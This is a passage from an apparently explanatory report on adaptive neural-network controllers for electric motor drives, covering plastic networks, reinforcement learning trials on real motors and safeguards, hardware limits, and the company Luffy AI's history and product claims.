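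Medvid and colleagues also made the pole ten times heavier or doubled gravity halfway through a run. Networks whose plasticity was switched on only at that point got 66% to 69% of the benefit of having it on throughout. This is good evidence that plasticity helped the networks adapt to the change, rather than just improving mediocre weights.

### Training on a varied digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation built to behave like a particular machine. To train an adaptive controller, a developer draws the twin's physical parameters at random before each trial, so that one twin represents a family of machines. Robotics researchers call this domain randomisation. For a motor, the core of the twin could be Newton's law for rotation. The program might draw the total inertia from anywhere between one and ten times the motor's own, and also vary the friction, the sensor noise and the delay in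 the loop. The network gets no label identifying the machine. Since no single response suits the whole range, controllers that adjust to the machine they are controlling tend to score best.

Training in a simulator removes the need for a large dataset. Ordinary training uses recorded examples labelled with the right answer, and nobody has recordings of the ideal torque for every pump and conveyor. A simulator generates experience as needed, and a score replaces the right answer. The search for a good controller could not run on real equipment because it has to try a great many bad ones. Dittrich and colleagues' leg-damage experiment used six billion steps for the plastic networks. At one millisecond per step, the pace of a typical speed loop, that would take 69 days of continuous running.

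The weakness of varied training, as Urzelai and Floreano pointed out in 2001, is that the designer must know in advance what will change. If the simulated inertia stops at ten times the motor's own and a customer attaches a load with fifteen times, the search has not selected for controllers that handle that load well. The search can also neglect rare cases inside the range, because it rewards average performance. When scores run from zero to a fixed maximum, a controller that fails completely on one machine in a hundred loses at most 1% of the maximum score. If the twin leaves out an effect entirely, such as the twisting of a shaft, the search cannot penalise controllers that set it off. Rohrs and colleagues exposed this mistake in the adaptive controllers of the 1980s.

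Adapting in use widens the range of conditions a controller can handle, but only to a limited extent. *RoboAda* (2026) adds an adapting layer to robot controllers whose own weights stay frozen. In simulation, when objects had 100 times their normal mass, one controller's success rate fell from 98.8% to 58.0%, and the adapter raised it to 76.5%. At 200 times the normal mass, the adapter raised the success rate only from 36.8% to 45.0%.

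Leung and colleagues' robots are an exception, since they coped with the real world after training on a twin with no random variation in its physics. Plasticity seems to have made up for some of the twin's errors. Leung and colleagues leave combining plasticity with randomised training to future work.

### How small such a network can be

A plastic network stores more numbers than a fixed one, because each connection stores its rule as well as its weight. An illustrative network, which is not Luffy's design, could have six inputs, twelve hidden units and one output. The inputs might be the target speed, the measured speed, the motor current, the accumulated error, the last output and the last change in speed, and the output might be a torque. The network would have 84 connections, with 6 × 12 into the hidden units and 12 × 1 out of them. Each connection would store six values (w, η, A, B,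 C and D), so at two bytes a value the network would take up 84 × 6 × 2 = 1,008 bytes.

Running the network takes 84 multiplications, and updating the weights takes about five more per connection. A full step therefore needs roughly 500, which a drive's chip can easily finish within a millisecond. Only the 84 weights change, so they would fit in 168 bytes of rewritable memory, and the rules for updating them could stay in permanent storage.

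Two-byte numbers limit how slowly a network can learn. If they cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.00003 apart, and any change smaller than half of that is lost in rounding.

The table applies the same 12 bytes per connection to the published networks.

| Network | Connections | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 84 | 1.0 kB |
| Urzelai and Floreano, wheeled robot | 144 | 1.7 kB |
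| Dittrich and colleagues, standard walking and swimming tasks | 160 to 368 | 1.9 to 4.4 kB |
| Leung and colleagues, beetle robot | 4,352 | 52 kB |
| Najarro and Risi, four-legged robot | 12,288 | 147 kB |

The smaller networks would fit easily into a typical drive's microcontroller, but the largest would fill or exceed the memory of many. A motor with one shaft is far simpler to control than a robot with 18 joints, so a smaller network is plausible.

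### Adapting with fixed weights

A network can also adapt without changing its weights. A recurrent network feeds some of its own values back in at the next step, and these values form its internal state. The PI controller is a simple example of adapting this way, because its gains stay fixed while its integral settles at a different value for each load torque. A recurrent network's state can hold more than a running total. Part of it could come to track how quickly the speed responds to torque, which indicates the inertia, and the rest of the network could adjust the strength of its response accordingly.

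In *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and Without Adaptive Synapses* (2003), Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen evolved both kinds of network for a task with changing conditions. They were surprised to find that fixed weights with an internal state could work better than evolved plasticity rules. Soltoggio and colleagues, including Stanley, later described the two results as similar and concluded that plastic networks were at that stage a proof of concept rather than a superior tool.

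Newer comparisons point both ways. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), a small recurrent network that could learn new tasks failed at all of them once its plasticity was removed. Dittrich and colleagues evolved plastic and recurrent networks with about the same number of adjustable values on four simulated bodies, with these average scores:

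| Task | Plastic | Recurrent, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 364 | 364 |
| One-legged hopper | 4,100 | 3,677 |
| Two-legged runner ("half cheetah") | 7,394 | 4,455 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,047 | 4,066 |

The plastic network won clearly on one task and modestly on another. But the bodies stayed the same throughout, so the scores measure how well each network moved rather than how well it adapted. The leg-damage test did measure adaptation, but it did not include a recurrent network.

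Medvid and colleagues have the best evidence that networks can handle changing conditions without changing their weights in use. They evolved recurrent networks to swing up a two-link pendulum whose lower link doubled in mass partway through. Networks with frozen weights did as well as networks with a preset plasticity rule, and marginally better than networks that evolved their own rule. Those that evolved their own rule also took three times as many generations to reach a good score. The search had found network structures that could cope with either mass.

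In the remaining case, the beetle robot walked with the plastic network, but the network with memory failed. Leung and colleagues think the losing networks had fitted themselves too closely to the simulated robot, whose weight was more evenly distributed than the real one's, and that a more faithful simulation might have narrowed the gap. Randomised training is the usual way to prevent this, but none of the three networks had it. They cite another group's finding that recurrent networks generalised best to unfamiliar robot bodies when training was randomised. The beetle experiment therefore favours plasticity under one kind of training, but it is still unclear which network would do better under randomised training, which a motor company would probably use.

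Much of robotics uses fixed or temporary weights. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) lists three ways current robots keep recent experience: as a short summary passed to the controller, in weights that gradient descent changes temporarily and the robot then discards, or as raw history. Rapid Motor Adaptation, an example of the summary method, first trains a controller in simulation with access to the true friction, payload and motor strength. A second network then learns to estimate those values from recent movement. In use, the controller acts on the second network's estimates, much as Åström and Wittenmark's 1973 regulator acted on its own.

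Fixed weights appeal to a drive maker because the network it ships is the one that was tested, and clearing the network's internal state restores it exactly. A plastic network changes its weights as it runs, so after a year it has weights that nobody has tested.

### Runaway weights

Those weights can keep growing even when a motor runs at constant speed. In the worked update, the weight rose by 0.024. If the activities stayed at 0.8 and 0.5, it would rise by the same amount at every update, or by 24 a second in a loop that runs every millisecond. To prevent this, the rule must bring the change to zero when the motor runs steadily, or something else must limit the weights.

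Plain Hebbian learning is also self-reinforcing, because a larger weight produces more activity, which produces a larger change. With a constant input of 1, an output equal to the weight and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 10% a step and is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. Oja's rule, from 1982, limits this growth by subtracting a term that grows with the weight. Its update is Δw = η·y·(x − y·w), and in the same example the weight climbs to 1 and stops. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (Lin and Chen, 2026) describes another option, the BCM rule, in which a connection strengthens only while the receiving unit is more active than its own recent level.

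The general formula has no such limit on the weights, so researchers add one. Those who followed Najarro and Risi mostly divide all the weights in a layer by the largest absolute value after each update. Weights of 0.5, −2 and 1 become 0.25, −1 and 0.5. In Dittrich and colleagues' tests, this raised the average score on the half cheetah from 3,370 to 6,385. However, a surge in one connection also weakens every other connection in its layer.

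Decay also limits weight growth, by removing a fraction of each weight at every update. Medvid and colleagues found that a decay of 1% cut the rate of harm by a factor of three to eight, with little loss of benefit. They also got better results on the pole task with a negative learning rate, which counteracts runaway growth by weakening connections between units that are active together. Decay is equivalent to the "leak" in older adaptive controllers and has the same drawback in quiet periods. At 1% per update, a weight that nothing renews halves in 69 updates. This is harmless when balancing a pole for 500 steps, but in a one-millisecond speed loop, 69 updates take only 0.07 seconds, so a drive would need a far smaller decay rate.

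Keeping weights within bounds does not keep the machine stable, as the Rohrs example showed for ordinary gains. Lin and Chen instead prove that, for a simplified form of evolution with reward-driven plasticity, average performance approaches that of the best network available. They assume that the rule's changes, on the whole, move the network towards better performance, but a buyer would want evidence of that. Good average performance over a long run is also little assurance that a motor won't oscillate for ten seconds.

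### Forgetting

A network can forget what it has learned even when its weights stay within bounds. Soltoggio and colleagues describe this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, as new learning overwriting old. For example, if a pump runs gently all night, its network's weights might shift towards gentle running, and the pump might respond badly when demand jumps in the morning.

Some plastic networks deal with this by relearning quickly. Dittrich and colleagues hung a 50-kilogram mass in a simulated robot's path. The collision triggered a burst of changes in the network's weights. The robot then recovered its gait, and the weights returned to almost exactly their earlier values. Relearning still leaves a period of poor control, which matters more for some loads than for others.

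Other remedies protect what a network has already learned. *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning* (2026) builds on the finding that connections between biological neurons can become harder to change the more firmly earlier learning has set them. *Dream to Remember* (2026) keeps the main network frozen and trains a small add-on to steer it. In two simulated benchmarks and on a real robot arm, this method did as well on the new task as retraining did, and it kept old skills substantially better.

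The simplest remedy is to stop the learning after a while. Medvid and colleagues cite a 2025 scheme that shrinks the learning rate by about 1% a step, so the network is practically fixed after 500 steps. A drive that did this would tune itself once, as drives with an autotune routine already do, and would need a trigger to start learning again when the load changed.

Stopping the updates can also be unsafe. In Dittrich and colleagues' fastest-learning networks, the weights swung back and forth in time with the robot's legs. When the updates paused, the robot could no longer walk, because the changing weights had become part of the control signal. On the half cheetah, updating less often or averaging the activities over several steps often let the weights settle. At 20 updates a second without averaging, they settled in 21% of trials, and with averaging over 20 steps they settled in 93%. A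 half-cheetah network evolved with slower, averaged updates kept walking when Dittrich and colleagues froze its weights. Such updates settled the weights less reliably on other bodies. On a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, 16 of the 25 networks that walked steadily with these updates still had swinging weights, as did every plastic network in the leg-damage test.

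## Learning controllers tested on real motors, 1990s to 2026

Most of the evidence for plastic networks comes from robots and simulations. Motor engineers have been trying neural networks since 1989, usually with weights that stay fixed after training. These networks replace the conventional controller, adjust its settings, or estimate quantities it needs, such as the load torque.

### The early neural controllers

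*Machine Learning for the Control and Monitoring of Electric Machine Drives* (Zhang, Wallscheid and Porrmann, 2021) describes a neural network trained in 1989 to imitate an inverter's existing current controller. It performed about as well as the original, and better when the error signal for one phase was missing. One of the more ambitious designs that followed in the early 1990s used two networks to model an induction motor and two others to control its currents and speed using those models. In simulation, the motor's response improved as the networks learned, and by the last change of speed or load they outperformed a finely tuned conventional controller.

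Zhang and colleagues quote an earlier assessment that industrial uses of neural networks in power electronics were "very few". Slow processors were a large part of the problem. The signal processors of the time did calculations one after another, while motor-control software typically has to update about 10,000 times a second, compared with a few dozen times for software that analyses live video. PI controllers also needed little computing power and were easy to design. Zhang and colleagues still considered hardware the main bottleneck when they wrote their review. They add that networks generally cannot extrapolate to events unlike those in their training, so a controller meant to keep working through many kinds of fault would need training on each one.

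### Learning by trial and error

Interest revived with reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, a formula that scores each moment of operation, and the training algorithm changes the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike neuroevolution, which usually scores a network on a whole run, reinforcement learning estimates how much each action contributed to the result.

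One common method trains the network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. After every action, the algorithm calculates a better prediction:

target = r + γ·max q(o′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, o′ is the next set of measurements, and q(o′, a′) is the network's prediction for then taking action a′. The "max" takes the highest prediction among the available actions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If r is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the highest prediction is 0.6, the target is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the network had predicted 0.50, training moves its prediction towards 0.64. After training, the controller always takes the action with the highest prediction.

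Wallscheid explains in *Learning control algorithms for power electronic systems* that learning controllers appeal to drive engineers because automated training could do much of the work of adapting a controller to new hardware. Conventional controllers for complicated converters can have a hundred or more adjustable settings, and adapting them takes a lot of staff time.

In early results from a project at Paderborn University in Germany, a learned controller was less accurate than a PI controller. Traue and Book (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Motor Control*, report that its mean error over 100 runs was 0.0631, nearly twice the PI controller's 0.0323, and that it settled further from its target. A network that keeps no running total of past errors can settle away from its target, as a proportional controller without an integral term can. *Steady-State Error Compensation in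 Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) proposes giving the network a second output that accumulates over time, and reports a test of this method on a simulated motor.

Book, Traue and colleagues (2021), in *Transferring Online Reinforcement Learning for Electric Motor Control*, took the Paderborn work on current control from simulation to real-world experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Current Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Machines* describes a similar process, with a controller-in-the-loop test between simulation and the test bench. Its learned controller then worked on the real motor over a wide range of operating points.

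### Ten minutes on a test bench

Schenke (2026), in *Direct Torque Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor Drives*, trained the network on the motor itself, which is rare. Most studies in Schenke's survey of reinforcement learning for drives and electricity grids both trained and tested their controllers in simulation.

The permanent-magnet motor was small, with a rated current of 13 amperes and a 50-volt direct-current supply. Its shaft power in training could not have exceeded about 600 watts. A second motor held the shaft at the speed each test required, and a sensor between them measured torque. The network ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure to do many calculations at once, while an ordinary workstation improved the network's weights and sent them back to the test bench.

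Schenke built two versions of the controller. The switching version picked one of the inverter's eight switch patterns 20,000 times a second. The voltage version set the motor's voltages 10,000 times a second and left the switching to conventional pulse-width modulation. Both used the same reward, which was lowest if the current exceeded 16 amperes and otherwise rose as the torque approached its target. Once the torque was within 0.1 newton-metres of the target, the reward rose further as the current fell, to encourage efficiency.

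An untrained network acts more or less at random, which could wreck the motor, so Schenke put a safeguard between the network and the inverter. The safeguard predicts the next current from

next current = A·(present current) + B·(voltage) + e

and continually re-estimates A, B and e from measurements by least squares, much as Åström and Wittenmark's 1973 regulator estimated its own two unknowns. If the network's choice would push the current above 13 amperes, the safeguard substitutes a safe action and the training algorithm marks the original choice down. The largest prediction error in Schenke's tests of the safeguard was 2.5 amperes, which fits inside the 3-ampere margin before the emergency shutdown.

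Schenke trained each version ten times from scratch, for ten minutes each time. Every run produced a working torque controller, and none caused an emergency shutdown. When the target torque jumped, the best switching controller took about 5 milliseconds to follow, and the best voltage controller took 2.2 milliseconds. *Learning to Control DC Motor for Micromobility in Real Time* (2021) gives a similar training time, 10 minutes 35 seconds, for a direct-current motor.

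However, both versions wasted current. In this type of motor, only the current at right angles to the rotor's field produces torque. The other component is useful at high speed but only adds heat at lower speeds, and the trained controllers kept it well away from zero. Based on the motor's nameplate data, a torque of 5 newton-metres takes 7.4 amperes of useful current. Adding 5 amperes of the other component would raise the heat in the windings from about 17 watts to 24, an increase equal to about 3% of the shaft's output at 500 revolutions per minute. Schenke suggests several possible causes, including too little training, a test programme that rewarded quick reactions over steady efficiency, and oscillation in the shaft.

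The ten minutes also exclude a good deal of preparation. To choose the training settings for the switching version, Schenke trained 500 variants on a simulation of a different motor, and 233 of them exceeded the motor's limits when tested. The best variant had ten layers of 560 units, or nearly three million weights, which was too many for the laboratory's hardware to run in time. Training on the real motor also required the torque sensor and a second motor, neither of which a factory pump has. The second motor forced the shaft through randomly changing speeds while the torque target jumped up and down.

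Schenke presents the work as a proof of concept that was not meant to match established methods, and accepts that a "performance gap" remains. In the thesis, Schenke also calls industrial adoption uncertain, mainly because the learned controller has no conventional guarantee of stability.

### One controller for many motors

Meta-reinforcement learning is meant to avoid training on each new motor by training one controller on many different machines, much as one would train it on the varied digital twins described earlier.

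*Meta-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Current Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor Drives* (Jakobeit, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2023) applied meta-reinforcement learning to current control across a wide range of motor power classes. Schenke's survey lists this work among the simulation studies. The same three researchers then developed a "universal" torque controller for permanent-magnet motors. Wallscheid reports in *New IEEE Transaction on Power Electronics Publications on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that this controller, trained in simulation, worked on laboratory motors, and he calls the result an important step towards drives that commission themselves.

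That goal is close to Luffy AI's, but these controllers adapt to the motor rather than the load, because current and torque control depend mainly on the motor's electrical properties. A universal torque controller could therefore replace the identification run without removing the need to tune the speed loop.

### Networks that tune a conventional controller

A more cautious design keeps the conventional controller and uses a neural network to adjust its settings. Martínez-Heredia and Mora (2026) did this in *Neural Network Tuning of FSMPC for Drives* for an induction motor with five phases instead of the usual three, running from a 300-volt supply. A PI controller regulated the motor's speed, and a predictive controller regulated its currents.

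At each step, a predictive controller uses a model of the motor to forecast the currents that each available switch pattern would produce, and applies the pattern with the lowest cost. With five phases there are 2⁵, or 32, patterns. The cost in this case was

J = (main current error)² + λ₁·(harmonic current error)² + λ₂·(number of switch changes)

Only the main currents produce torque. A larger λ₁ suppresses the harmonic currents more strongly, and a larger λ₂ makes the transistors switch less often, which keeps them cooler. Improving one term tends to worsen the others. The network's four outputs were λ₁, λ₂ and the speed controller's gains, Kp and Ki.

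Martínez-Heredia and Mora collected the training data from the motor itself. They started with roughly calculated settings, stepped the target speed up and down, and after each step changed the settings slightly in the direction that improved the results. Trying every combination of ten values per setting would have required 10,000 tests at each operating point, far too many for a test bench. They combined response time, speed error, torque ripple and harmonic current into one score, and set fixed limits on overshoot and switching frequency. Each test took less than a minute, and covering the motor's whole range took a few minutes.

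The control program ran on a TMS320F28335, an ordinary signal processor for motor control, which supports the idea that a tuner can work without special hardware. The preprint demonstrates the procedure but gives no performance figures, update rate or comparison with fixed settings, so the procedure's benefit is unknown.

The network's only inputs are the motor's speed and its target speed, neither of which indicates the load. If the inertia on the shaft doubled, the network would still output the same settings for the same pair of speeds. In effect, it is gain scheduling with a network in place of the prepared table.

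*Optimal Weighting Factors Design for Model Predictive Current Controller* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the cost weights of a permanent-magnet motor's predictive controller while the motor is running.

A neural network can also set the targets that a conventional controller follows. Dong, Li and colleagues at the University of Alabama, with a co-author from Mercedes-Benz, did this for electric-vehicle motors in *Neural Network with Cloud-Based Training for MTPA, Flux-Weakening and MTPV Control* (2023). Many combinations of the two current components can produce the same torque, and the network picks the one with the smallest total current that the available voltage allows. Carmakers usually store these combinations in large tables, which take a long time to measure and don't adjust for changes such as ageing magnets. The network runs on a low-cost signal processor, and Dong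 and colleagues tested it in simulation and on hardware.

They kept the network's weights fixed on the vehicle because they think training during operation is hard to do in real time, and that noise or disturbances could destabilise the weights, with potentially "disastrous effects" on the drive. They propose collecting data from the vehicle and retraining the network in the cloud every few weeks or months. Retraining that often is enough for a magnet that weakens over years, but too slow for a conveyor whose load changes within seconds.

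### Networks that estimate what the controller needs

Some of the best early results were in estimation. Zhang and colleagues describe a network of only 31 units that estimated an induction motor's magnetic flux with a typical error of 0.1%. Another design from about the same time continuously updated its estimate of the rotor's time constant. Field-oriented control needs this value to locate the rotor's field, but the value changes as the rotor warms up.

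Bekhiti, Al-Sabur and Sharkawy (2025), in *A New Adaptive Flux-Oriented Control Framework for Induction Motors*, tested an estimator that keeps learning while the motor runs. They used a 1.1-kilowatt induction motor and a controller that worked without a speed sensor. A dSPACE DS1104 laboratory control board ran the control loop 20,000 times a second, although the current and voltage sensors supplied only 12,000 readings a second.

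The network has a single layer of bell-shaped units. It estimates the torque that the motor's equations leave out, including the load, and the controller allows for that torque when it sets the current. At every step, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights based on the speed error. If the weights grow past a set limit, the program scales them back to prevent instability. This makes the method more like the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s than the Hebbian networks.

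Bekhiti and colleagues reversed the motor between 150 and −150 radians per second while its load and electrical properties varied. They report that torque responded in 0.65 milliseconds and that steady speed error fell from 0.65 to 0.08 radians per second. They call this a 91% reduction, but the two figures give 88%. They use Lyapunov's method to prove that the errors shrink over time. The proof assumes that the motor's equations are correct except for the part the network learns, so it is still open to the 1983 objection by Rohrs and colleagues about fast behaviour missing from the equations.

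### When the network is wrong

The choice of design determines how quickly an error can do damage.

| Design | What the network sets | Likely result of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Voltages or switch patterns | Excess current, within a millisecond |
| Tuner | Gains or cost weights | Sluggish or oscillating control |
| Estimator | Load torque, speed or motor properties | Wasted current, or steady running at the wrong speed |

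Schenke's motor shows the danger of replacement. Its inverter can apply about 33 volts, and its windings have an inductance of 1.44 millihenries, so at standstill the current can rise by roughly 23 amperes per millisecond. Starting from zero, the current would reach the 16-ampere limit in 0.7 milliseconds, during which the switching controller updates 14 times. That is too fast for a person to intervene, and a supervisory program would have to run nearly as fast as the network.

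With a tuner, the conventional controller keeps correcting errors even if its gains are poor. The drive can reject gains outside a tested range, limit how quickly they change, and return to the last good set if the speed starts to oscillate. These protections are much simpler than Schenke's safeguard, but they are not complete, as the Rohrs example showed.

An estimator's mistakes can be harder to notice. If it misplaced the rotor's field by 20 degrees in a simple permanent-magnet motor, each ampere would produce 6% less torque. The speed loop would compensate by raising the current, and the windings would give off about 13% more heat, but the motor would otherwise run normally. In a drive without a speed sensor, an error in the estimated speed is worse, because the speed loop holds the motor at the wrong speed.

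A tuner looks like the safest of the three for an industrial drive, if the conventional controller it tunes can do the job with suitable gains.

### Baselines and energy

Claims that a network performs better depend on what it is compared with. MathWorks' *FOC of PMSM Using Reinforcement Learning*, an example for the company's modelling software, replaces the PI current controllers with a learned one and is a useful comparison for the experiments above.

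| Work | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traue and Book | Comparison over 100 runs | PI controller | Mean error nearly twice as large |
| MathWorks | Simulation | PI controllers | Similar speed tracking |
| Schenke | Real motor, 13 A | None | New torque reached in 2.2 to 5 ms |
| Martínez-Heredia and Mora | Real motor, five-phase | None | No figures |
| Bekhiti and colleagues | Real motor, 1.1 kW | Field-oriented control and other methods | Steady speed error 88% lower |

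The learned controllers in the first two rows did no better than PI control. Bekhiti and colleagues report the clearest improvement, but part of their evidence is a comparison with other groups' published results, which came from different motors and test conditions. *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient-Based Actor–Critic Reinforcement Learning for Torque Ripple Minimization* also reports an improvement on hardware, with smoother torque than two conventional methods produced. The test motor was a switched reluctance motor, a type prone to uneven torque, so there was more to improve than in the motors that drive most pumps and fans.

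A team may spend months developing a new controller but only an afternoon tuning the old one it is compared with. For someone buying an industrial drive, the fair baseline is a good commercial drive that has just run its own autotune routine on the actual load. The test would then change the load without retuning either controller. None of the comparisons in the table was done this way.

The results also mostly concern torque, speed and current, with little on energy use. A motor can follow its target more closely without using less electricity, and Schenke's controllers followed their targets quickly but used more current than necessary. Schenke leaves an efficiency comparison with conventional control to future work and warns that measuring efficiency accurately during operation may be difficult. EnCN, a German energy research campus, has a project to make reinforcement learning practical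 for drives and says that it could contribute significantly to industrial energy savings, though this is a hope rather than a measured result.

### Chips with neural accelerators

Hardware is becoming less of a limit on learned controllers. Wallscheid notes that FPGAs and neural processing units (NPUs) can run one in microseconds. An NPU is a circuit that does a neural network's multiplications and additions in parallel, leaving the main processor free for other work. In late 2024, Texas Instruments announced motor-control chips with a built-in NPU and promoted them mainly for detecting faults.

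Whether a drive needs such a chip depends on the network's size and how often it runs. The 168-megahertz processor in the earlier example has 8,400 clock ticks per update in a loop that runs 20,000 times a second. A network with 10,000 weights would exceed that limit even at one multiplication per tick. The best network in Schenke's simulated search would need about 56 billion multiplications a second. Engineers can shrink a network by removing weights that matter little and storing the rest less precisely, but replacing the current controller with a network of this kind would still require an FPGA or an accelerator.

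A small network in the speed loop, such as the earlier example with 84 connections, runs easily on the same processor. A tuner that updates the gains a few times a second needs even less computing time. Luffy's claim that customers need no new hardware is therefore plausible for a small network that controls speed or adjusts gains, as long as the drive's chip has some spare processing time and memory. Accelerators will allow larger networks in future drives, but for drives already installed in factories, the network has to fit on the existing chip and the manufacturer has to provide a way to install it.

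## Luffy AI from its founding in 2019 to spring 2026

Both founders of Luffy AI were fusion physicists. Matthew Carr has a PhD in plasma physics and nuclear fusion technology from the University of Sydney. He worked on renewable energy before joining the Joint European Torus (JET), a large experimental reactor at Culham with tens of thousands of sensors. He began combining control systems with data science there, according to an interview he gave to the trade publication IoT Insider.

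Carr met Alex Meakins at the UK Atomic Energy Authority in 2013, according to Luffy AI's *Revolutionising Industrial Control with Adaptive Intelligence*. Both were senior physicists working on statistical techniques, algorithms and physical modelling. That year, the London laboratory DeepMind presented a neural network that had learned to play Atari video games. Carr and Meakins watched the AI boom that followed and noticed how little it had changed control systems. They founded Luffy in 2019 as a spinout of the authority. Rob Buckingham, who runs the authority's robotics centre, sits on the company's board.

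Luffy AI describes Meakins's doctorate as a PhD in fusion and plasma physics from Imperial College London in its list of leaders, but as a PhD in neuroevolution in its history of the founders. According to that history, Meakins believed that neuroevolution and plasticity could produce networks that learn at the edge, so a PhD in neuroevolution makes the company's main idea look like the product of doctoral research.

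A 2005 conference paper by Meakins, McDonald and colleagues, *Applying Advanced Statistical Techniques to Tokamak L-H Threshold Data*, fits the plasma-physics version better. They studied how much heating power a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor, needs before its plasma switches to a state that holds heat better. The first author, A. J. Meakins of Imperial College, is presumably Luffy's co-founder. The team fitted neural networks to records from JET and cut the prediction error by 5% to 10% compared with the usual formulas. After filtering, they had only 73 data points from one set of experiments and 42 from another, which they blamed for the modest improvement. They did not use neuroevolution, but a plasma-physics thesis could still have used it as a method, so both descriptions may be partly right.

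### From drones to furnaces and motors

Luffy says it worked on robotics first and moved into industrial processes later. The two overlapped for a time. *Luffy AI*, a profile by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, describes the company developing a flight controller for drones alongside controllers for thermal actuators, which heat or cool equipment.

In July 2022 Chrysalix Venture Capital (2022) announced it had put seed money into Luffy through a fund for robotics and factory technology. Carr said the company could already demonstrate its technology and the money would help it become a leader in "Industry 4.0", a loose term for factories run with networked sensors and software. In June 2024 Momenta (2024), a venture firm that specialises in industry, led another investment. Carr said the aim this time was to find more customers and explore new industrial uses.

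Neither Chrysalix nor Momenta disclosed how much it had invested. Both named petrochemicals, manufacturing, chemicals, metals and mining, and aviation as markets, but did not mention electric motors. Charles Haythornthwaite of Chrysalix and Michael Dolbec of Momenta, who spoke for their firms in the announcements, also appear on Luffy's list of directors. Bow Capital and UKI2S had also invested by the time of the Series A.

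Motors were the company's first target by July 2026, so it probably shifted its emphasis in the two years after Momenta's investment. In the IoT Insider interview, Carr talks mainly about motors, pumps and ventilation, and says Luffy is working with large industrial partners in logistics, wastewater pumping, and heating and cooling networks. Heat seems to have remained part of the business, since Luffy's leadership list includes a product manager for furnaces but nobody whose title mentions motors.

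Motors suit a small company that wants to sell the same product many times, because Newton's law for rotation describes both a pump in one factory and a conveyor in another, with different numbers. A furnace or moulding tool usually needs its own model.

### What the company has disclosed about its networks

Luffy trains its controllers on data generated by physics models and digital twins, so a customer needs no historical records. The company says it can often start from models the customer's engineers already have. Its staff work with the customer on a "training curriculum" that covers physical tolerances, safety limits, different operating scenarios and uncertainty about the equipment. This approach resembles robotics researchers' use of varied digital twins, but Luffy does not give the range of variation or explain how it scores a controller during training.

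After installation, the network continues to adapt on the device. Carr compares this to a newborn deer, which can walk within an hour because its brain is ready to adapt quickly to its body. In a plastic network, the evolutionary search would correspond to the evolution of the deer's ancestors, and the learning rule would correspond to the newborn's adaptation in its first hour. Luffy AI describes the learning system as embedded in the network itself and elsewhere refers to how its networks "are evolved". Both remarks fit the evolved Hebbian networks of Najarro and Risi and the researchers who followed them. But Luffy also writes of continuously retraining its models on new data, which in ordinary machine learning would mean gradient descent. The company has not published its learning rule, so the resemblance to Hebbian networks is an inference.

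The user can change the controller's goal during operation, for example from best performance to saving energy. To allow this, Luffy would have to train either one network with the goal as an input or a separate network for each goal.

Luffy also claims that its controllers successfully adapt to conditions "they have never encountered before", with no human involved. Published research on plastic networks supports a weaker claim, since Najarro and Risi's simulated robot walked much more slowly with an injury it had not trained with. Chrysalix said the technology is also easier to explain than conventional AI. An engineer can inspect the physics model used in training, but that does not explain what a network is doing after its weights have changed on site.

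It is also unclear how much work Luffy has to do for each customer. *Luffy AI banks £8.1m as former fusion scientists take on a century* (Young, 2026) quotes Kate Ronayne of BGF praising a "self-commissioning, one-size-fits-all approach". Developing a model and a curriculum with each customer's engineers is closer to consultancy. Both descriptions could be true if Luffy trains one network on a wide range of simulated motors and loads, and does custom work only for furnaces and other processes. The range of simulated loads would then be one of the motor product's most important specifications, and Luffy has not published it.

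The company's technology page offers two white papers, which may fill some of these gaps. The page mentions no patents, but it suggests that a manufacturer could build the software into a new product as a "secret algorithm", so Luffy may be relying partly on secrecy to protect its work.

### Three sizes of network

Luffy sorts its networks by memory and speed. The last column of the table is an inference from the update rates.

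| Luffy's name | Where it runs | Memory | Updates per second | What it could control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano AI | Drives and other devices with embedded chips | Under 1 kB | Over 100 | A drive's process loop or its gains, and possibly its speed loop |
| Micro AI | Factory controllers and edge computers | 1 to 25 kB | 10 to 100 | Temperatures, levels, and target speeds sent to a drive |
| Mini AI | Software that supervises a plant | Over 25 kB | Under 10 | Targets for several machines, and advice to operators |

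A network at the bottom of the Nano range, with 100 updates a second, acts every 10 milliseconds. In that time, the Siemens drive described earlier runs its current loop 40 times, its speed loop 10 times and its process loop two or three times. The network would therefore be far too slow to replace the current loop, and a poor substitute for the speed loop. It could often replace the process loop, because a tank's level or a room's temperature hardly changes in 10 milliseconds. It could also adjust the gains of the drive's existing speed controller, which rarely need to change that fast.

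"Over 100" has no upper limit, however, and a network this small could run much faster. The illustrative plastic network with 84 connections would use roughly the whole Nano allowance. Running it 1,000 times a second would take about 0.3% of a 168-megahertz processor's time, assuming one multiplication per clock tick. If Luffy's networks are of similar size, a processor like this could run them fast enough for the speed loop. This estimate does not show whether they would control speed well and remain stable.

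The size limit forces a trade-off between the number of connections and the freedom in how each one learns. If every connection shared a single learning rule, each would need only its own two-byte weight, and nearly 500 would fit in a kilobyte. The Micro range, at up to 25 kilobytes, has room for about 2,000 connections with individual rules, roughly half as many as the physical beetle robot needed.

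IoT Insider gives a different memory figure, reporting that some of Luffy's models need as little as 10 kilobytes. That could be for a Micro network, or for a smaller network and the program that runs it. A drive manufacturer would need to know the total, because the program, the stored rules and the working memory all have to fit on the chip.

The most important missing detail is what the network in a drive sets. Luffy calls its products "AI controllers", which could mean that they replace the conventional controller or, more safely, only tune it.

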